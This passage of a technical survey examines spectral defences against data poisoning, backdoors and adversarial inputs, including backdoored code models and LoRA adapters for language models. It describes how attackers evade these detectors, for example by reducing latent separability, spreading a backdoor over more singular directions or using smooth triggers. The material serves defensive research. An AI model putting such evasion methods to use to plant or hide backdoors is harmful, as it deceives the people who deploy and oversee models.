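| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 → 190 | 58.3% → 57.2% | 0.7% → 99.4% |
| Phi-2, question answering | 2,560 → 1,500 | 84.0% → 77.5% | 45.5% → 86.0% |

A trigger success rate of about 10% is consistent with having no backdoor, since about a tenth of the images in a ten-class dataset belong to the chosen class. Removing two of ten singular directions made the trigger work almost every time and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

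The formula for truncation shows how this can happen. Suppose that, for an image with the trigger, the correct class leads the attacker's class by 2 at full rank, and the directions to be discarded contribute 3 to that lead. After truncation, the correct class trails by 1, because the retained directions already favoured the attacker's class and the discarded ones had outweighed them.

The result for the language model Phi-2 is weaker. Its backdoor was only partly dormant at full rank, where the trigger already worked 45.5% of the time. Truncation also noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

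Truncation is therefore risky as a defence for models from untrusted sources. A test of the full-rank model could miss the backdoor, and truncating the weights afterwards could activate it. But the experiments don't show how often this would happen by chance, because the attacker had prepared the CIFAR-10 models for truncation to rank 8.

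## Can spectral analysis detect poisoned data and adversarial inputs?

Evans and Tanner needed control over training to plant backdoors that stayed hidden until truncation. An attacker can also plant a backdoor just by supplying training data. For example, the attacker can add a small mark, called the trigger, to some images and label them all as one target class. The network then has to treat marked images differently from ordinary ones, so the poisoned images may stand out in its activations. Several defences use singular vectors to look for these images. The defences work well when the poison shifts the activations far in one direction, but some attacks succeed without such a shift. Detectors for adversarial inputs have a similar weakness.

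### Scoring examples along the top singular direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the attacker can change the training data but doesn't train the model. The defender first trains a network on all the data, including any poison. For each class, the defender then collects the activations of its training images at a late layer and subtracts their average. These centred activations form the rows of a matrix M, whose top right singular vector is v. Image xᵢ receives the score

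τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄)·v)²,

where R(xᵢ) is its activation vector and R̄ is the class average. If the defender expects a share of at most ε to be poisoned, the method removes the highest-scoring 1.5ε of each class and trains a new network on the rest.

The procedure has to be run on the network's activations. It failed on raw pixels, where ordinary variation between images hid the trigger. Amplifying the trigger helps a network fit the training data, because the trigger alone predicts the label. Simpler scores, such as the length of the activation vector or its projection onto a random direction, left the two groups overlapping.

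A lemma gives conditions under which the method should work. Suppose that the means of the clean and poisoned activations are a distance D apart, and that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

there is a threshold along v such that fewer than a share ε of clean examples lie beyond it and fewer than a share ε of poisoned ones fall short of it. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem. When 5% of a class is poisoned, 5% of the clean examples is nearly as many images as all the poison. If those clean images had the highest scores, removing 1.5ε of the class would be certain to remove only about half of the poison.

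The experimental results were much better than this worst case. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. The table shows some of their results.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Trigger success before removal | Poisoned images left | Trigger success after retraining | Same rate in a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
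| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92% to 93%. The method missed the most poison where the backdoor was weakest, which fits the idea that a network separates the poisoned images more as it learns the trigger. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class to increase the ordinary variation. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests with poison in that class.

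### How far must the poison shift the activations?

Suppose a share p of a class is poisoned, and the poison's mean lies a distance D from the clean mean. If both groups have variance σ² along the line joining the two means, the variance of the whole class along that line is

σ² + p(1 − p)D².

The second term comes from the gap between the groups. Suppose that the clean images vary more in some harmless direction, such as the animal's pose, with variance 3σ². The poison determines the top singular vector only if p(1 − p)D² exceeds 2σ². This requires D to be more than about 6.5σ with 5% poison and more than about 14σ with 1% poison.

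Below that level, the method can fail even when the poison would be easy to find. With 1% poison and D = 10σ, a threshold halfway between the two means would separate poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. But the top singular vector would point along pose, so the method would remove images of animals in unusual poses.

Measurements by Tran and colleagues follow the pattern in the formula. Without poison, the three largest singular values for the bird class were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With marked images of planes added, they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as if the poison had added one new direction with a larger singular value than the ordinary ones. The cat class showed the same pattern.

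The sizes also roughly agree, if the researchers added 500 images and took the singular values from the centred activations. The class average moved by 6.2 and the poison made up one eleventh of the class, so the clean and poisoned means were about 68 apart. That gap adds about 380 to the variance. The top singular value corresponds to a variance of about 470, compared with 285 for the clean class. On these figures, the poison dominated because it moved the activations so far.

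### Whitening the clean activations

The defender can remove the advantage of harmless directions by whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the variance would then be 1 for pose and 1 + p(1 − p)D²/σ² for the poisoned direction. With unlimited data, any nonzero shift would give the poisoned direction the highest variance.

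With limited data, the poison's effect must still exceed random variation in the sample. For 5,000 examples with 64 normally distributed activations each, the threshold is p(1 − p)D²/σ² = √(64/5,000), or about 0.11, by a standard result in random-matrix theory. With 1% poison, the top direction begins to line up with the shift when D is about 3.4σ, instead of 14σ.

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would give the poisoned direction a variance of 1, like every other direction, and erase the signal. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate the clean mean and covariance with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a minority of unusual examples. They report that their defence completely removed the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks had worked, even where earlier methods could not detect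 the poison.

SPECTRE also avoids relying on a single direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) sets out its score for a whitened, centred activation h as

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(a(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1)),

where Σ is the covariance of the whitened data, including the poison, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. The setting a controls how strongly the score favours directions with excess variance. At a = 0, every direction counts equally and the score depends only on the length of h. As a grows without limit, the score becomes the squared projection onto the top direction, as in the 2018 method.

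Later tests of SPECTRE were less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studied backdoors in small synthetic training sets that summarise larger ones. SPECTRE found the poison in some cases, including one on photographs of house numbers, but could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that SPECTRE failed against stronger attacks, such as those with more poisoned images. SPECTRE found more of the difficult cases when, as the paper proposed, another method removed some of the poison first.

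More poison can make defence harder, even though detection should benefit from p(1 − p), which grows until half of the class is poisoned. Robust estimates rely on a large majority of clean examples, so a bigger poisoned minority can distort them. The defence must also find a larger fraction of the poison. If 1% poison is enough to plant a backdoor, a defender who starts with 10% has to remove more than nine tenths of it.

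### When clean and poisoned activations overlap

Whitening can help a defender who is looking in the wrong direction, but only if some direction separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. Suppose that after whitening, the means of the two groups are only two standard deviations apart and 1% of the class is poisoned. Even if the defender knew the best direction, a threshold halfway between the means would catch 84% of the poisoned images but also flag 16% of the clean ones, so only about 5% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

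These defences therefore assume latent separability, meaning that clean and poisoned examples form distinguishable groups in the network's activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that this holds for a varied set of existing attacks. They then designed attacks that reduced the separation while keeping a high success rate on standard image datasets, and defences based on the assumption performed poorly against them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence needs some assumption about the data or the attack, because detecting poison without one isn't a well-defined task.

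An attack can defeat the method without specifically targeting this assumption. Hammoud and Ghanem (2021), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, ran the 2018 method on three networks with 0.4% of the training images poisoned.

| Network | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 6% | 7.3% |
| ResNet34 | 45% | 6.3% |
| ResNet50 | 33% | 7.2% |

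On DenseNet121, the method did no better than choosing images at random. It looks more useful on ResNet34, but it probably wouldn't have protected the network. If these were the study's CIFAR-10 models, 0.4% is 200 images, and about 110 poisoned images would have remained. In the same study, 100 were enough for the trigger to work 66% of the time on ResNet34.

Those 200 images would make up about 4% of the target class, close to the lower share that Tran and colleagues used, so rarity alone can't explain the failure. The poison must have shifted the activations less, or in a less consistent direction, relative to ordinary variation.

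### How many singular vectors for code models?

Language models for code can acquire backdoors in the same way. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that summarise code, so that a trigger in the code produced a fixed, misleading summary. Without a defence, all their attacks worked every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

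They varied the number k of top singular vectors used for scoring, the share of data removed (10% or 15%) and the model that supplied the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5). After each removal, they retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked. The table gives average success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Share of data poisoned | Using 1, 2 or 3 vectors | Using 10 to 50 vectors |
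|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 10.8% ± 6.8 |
| 5% | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 82.2% ± 10.4 |
| 10% | 90.1% ± 7.9 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

The variance formula explains the first row well. At 1%, the poison may add too little variance to reach the top three directions but enough to appear among the first ten or more. Le and colleagues also recommend using few vectors for higher poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak because the intervals in the second and third rows overlap almost completely. At those rates, neither choice worked well on average.

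The usual configuration uses ten vectors and removes a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues report that a different configuration did better in six of nine scenarios and reduced trigger success by an average of 41.67 percentage points, but their table shows lower trigger success in only five. They also picked the best of 28 configurations after measuring the outcome, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that. The most resistant attack used a trigger with random variation at a 10% poisoning rate, and the best configuration still left its success rate at 99%.

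Earlier studies often judged a defence by recall, the share of poisoned examples it removes. Le and colleagues found that recall had a rank correlation of 0.31 with how well the defence protected the retrained model. The share of the remaining data that is clean had a correlation of 0.76, and they recommend using it instead. Part of that advantage may come from pooling results from different poisoning rates, because the two measures must rank defences in the same order when the poisoning rate and the amount removed are both fixed.

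A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model with 1.5 billion parameters, shows the problem with both measures. The published figures imply that the defence removed roughly 91% to 96% of the poison at a 1% poisoning rate. Increasing the number of vectors from 10 to 50 halved trigger success for two kinds of trigger, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%, but success stayed at 100% for a fixed trigger. These success rates are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from very few test cases. Still, a handful of missed poisoned examples can apparently keep a backdoor working.

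### Screening adapters without running them

Many people customise a language model by downloading an adapter, a small low-rank update that they add to the model's weights. They rarely have the adapter's training data, so they usually can't use a method that scores training examples. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues examine the singular values of the update instead in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They assume that a backdoor is a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, and that such a rule concentrates the update in a few singular directions.

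One method for detecting backdoored adapters calculates five numbers for each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values, the entropy of the singular values (low when a few dominate), and the kurtosis of the entries (high when a few are extreme). A simple classifier is trained on these 20 numbers from 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. When tested on 50 new adapters of each kind, it made no mistakes for any of three model families, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

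Each test included only 50 clean adapters, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% could still get a perfect score. At that rate, 10,000 clean adapters would produce almost 600 false alarms. The test adapters also had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new type of backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need labelled examples for each model family.

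The signal was partly readable in one model, Llama. The researchers listed the 20 words that the top singular direction of one matrix promoted most, and checked whether the attacker's chosen output was among them. It was usually missing when 1% of the adapter's training data was poisoned. When 5% was poisoned, its average rank was 4.75.

The two studies of adapters differ on how well the size of an update reveals a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest indicator, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size separated its clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. An update's size also depends on ordinary training choices, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, so a threshold that works for one collection of adapters may fail for another.

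Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector. They suggest that such an attacker could spread the backdoor over more singular directions or attention matrices, though the backdoor might lose some effectiveness. Until someone measures that loss, the perfect scores apply only to attackers who don't try to evade the detector.

### Low-variance components at test time

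Adversarial inputs are harder to detect than poisoned data in one respect. A poisoner has to supply many examples that teach the same trigger, so the defender can look for what they have in common. An adversarial input may arrive alone, with a perturbation made just for it, so the defender must already know which directions to check.

One approach looks along the principal components in which ordinary data vary least. These are properties of the data and need not match the bottom singular directions of a layer's weights. If λᵢ is the variance of clean inputs along component vᵢ and μ is their mean, a natural score is

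Σ (vᵢ·(x − μ))² / λᵢ,

added up over the low-variance components. If clean inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 along one of them, a perturbation that adds 0.05 there is five standard deviations out. Along a component with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would be lost in ordinary variation.

Spectral detection assumes that attacks change the data along directions in which clean data hardly vary. Ordinary gradient attacks may do so, because their objective doesn't penalize it. For example, the pixels at the edges of MNIST images are nearly always black, so even a slight change there is suspicious. But those pixels carry little information about which digit is shown, so an attacker could leave them unchanged with almost no loss of effectiveness.

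In general, an attacker can confine the perturbation to the high-variance components. If the boundary is flat and the projection of its normal vector onto those components has half the vector's length, the perturbation must be twice as long as it would be without this restriction. Paiton and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a median shortest perturbation of just over 0.1, so doubling it would still leave it well within the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. The restriction would make the perturbation too long only if the network relied almost entirely on low-variance components.

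Other detectors apply principal component analysis to activations instead of pixels. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that Carlini and Wagner showed detectors of this general kind can be vulnerable to attack. One of the ten detectors measured how densely training activations were packed around an input. Detection became substantially harder when Carlini and Wagner added that density to the attack's objective.

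### Local intrinsic dimension

Ma and colleagues proposed measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an input. Let F(r) be the share of data within distance r. The local intrinsic dimension at that distance is

rF′(r)/F(r).

If the data fill an m-dimensional region evenly, F(r) is proportional to rᵐ and the formula gives m. In practice, the method estimates it from the distances r₁ … r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

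−[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

For example, suppose an input lies on a flat surface of data and has four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The estimate is 1.7. Moving the input a distance of 1 straight off the surface changes the distances to 1.03, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.41, which are much more alike, so the estimate rises to 5.9. The method therefore assumes that an adversarial input has moved away from the surface on which ordinary data lie.

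Random noise also moves an image off that surface. To distinguish adversarial images from noisy ones, Ma and colleagues computed the estimate at every layer of the network and trained a classifier on the results, counting noisy images as harmless. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images became distinguishable only in the fully connected layers near the output.

On three image datasets, the detector had an AUC of 0.976 to 0.992 against the strongest attack tested. Against a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the AUC was only 0.82. A detector trained only on one-step attacks could also detect several others, with an AUC of 0.93 for the strongest of them. Different attacks therefore seem to leave similar traces when the attacker isn't trying to hide them.

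Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to keep the perturbation short, change the label and lower the estimated dimension at once. It failed on every image when the detector used all the layers. When the detector used one layer, it failed on every MNIST image and on 95.7% and 97.2% of images in the other two datasets.

These failure rates are too high to be good evidence of robustness. The attack's objective penalised long perturbations but set no maximum length, so a successful input always exists, because the attacker could turn the image into an ordinary picture of another class that the detector accepts. An attack that fails nearly every time must therefore be missing such inputs. One likely reason is that the estimate depends on which training examples are nearest, and this set changes abruptly as the input moves, which makes gradients unreliable for finding them.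 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported in 2018 that they had circumvented this detector.

### Fourier spectra

"Spectral" can also refer to the frequencies in an image rather than the singular values of a matrix. Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *3S-Attack*, which divides backdoor defences into those that examine pixels, frequencies and learned features. Under this classification, the method of Tran and colleagues examines learned features. Frequency-based detectors assume that an attack adds patterns that natural images rarely contain, usually fine detail.

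*Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes a filter of this kind. The filter's designers had found that poisoned images from existing attacks contained high-frequency artefacts even when people couldn't see the trigger. But Yin and colleagues describe later triggers that change pixel values smoothly and so avoid unusual peaks in the frequency spectrum. A backdoor doesn't need fine detail, because a network can also learn a smooth pattern.

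Removing fine detail from images can fail for the same reason, and it can also reduce accuracy on clean images. When Hammoud and Ghanem applied JPEG compression to the inputs of a backdoored ResNet18, the trigger's success rate fell only from 99.4% to 83.2%, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.4% to 86.9%. They also found that an attacker who expected compression could design the backdoor to withstand it.

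Adversarial inputs don't need high frequencies either. SimBA usually did better on ImageNet when it searched mostly low frequencies, so avoiding the frequencies such a detector checks generally helped the attack.
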